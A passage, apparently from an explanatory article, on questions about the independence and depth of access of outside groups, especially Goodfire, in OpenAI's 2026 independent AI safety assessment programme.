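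Goodfire's independence has come into question for another reason. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI's leaders spoke with Goodfire several times during the summer, while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand the security breaches. Mowshowitz says Goodfire turned down a sale.

Critics say the four agreements fall short of the employee-like access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects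 to deepen the relationships over time.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) calls the details of Goodfire's work the vaguest of the four, because nobody has defined the "deep access" it will have. No results have appeared so far. To judge whether Goodfire's tools help with models of this size, outsiders would need to know which faults the tools found, whether OpenAI's existing monitors had already caught them, and whether the fixes held up on tests not used in training.
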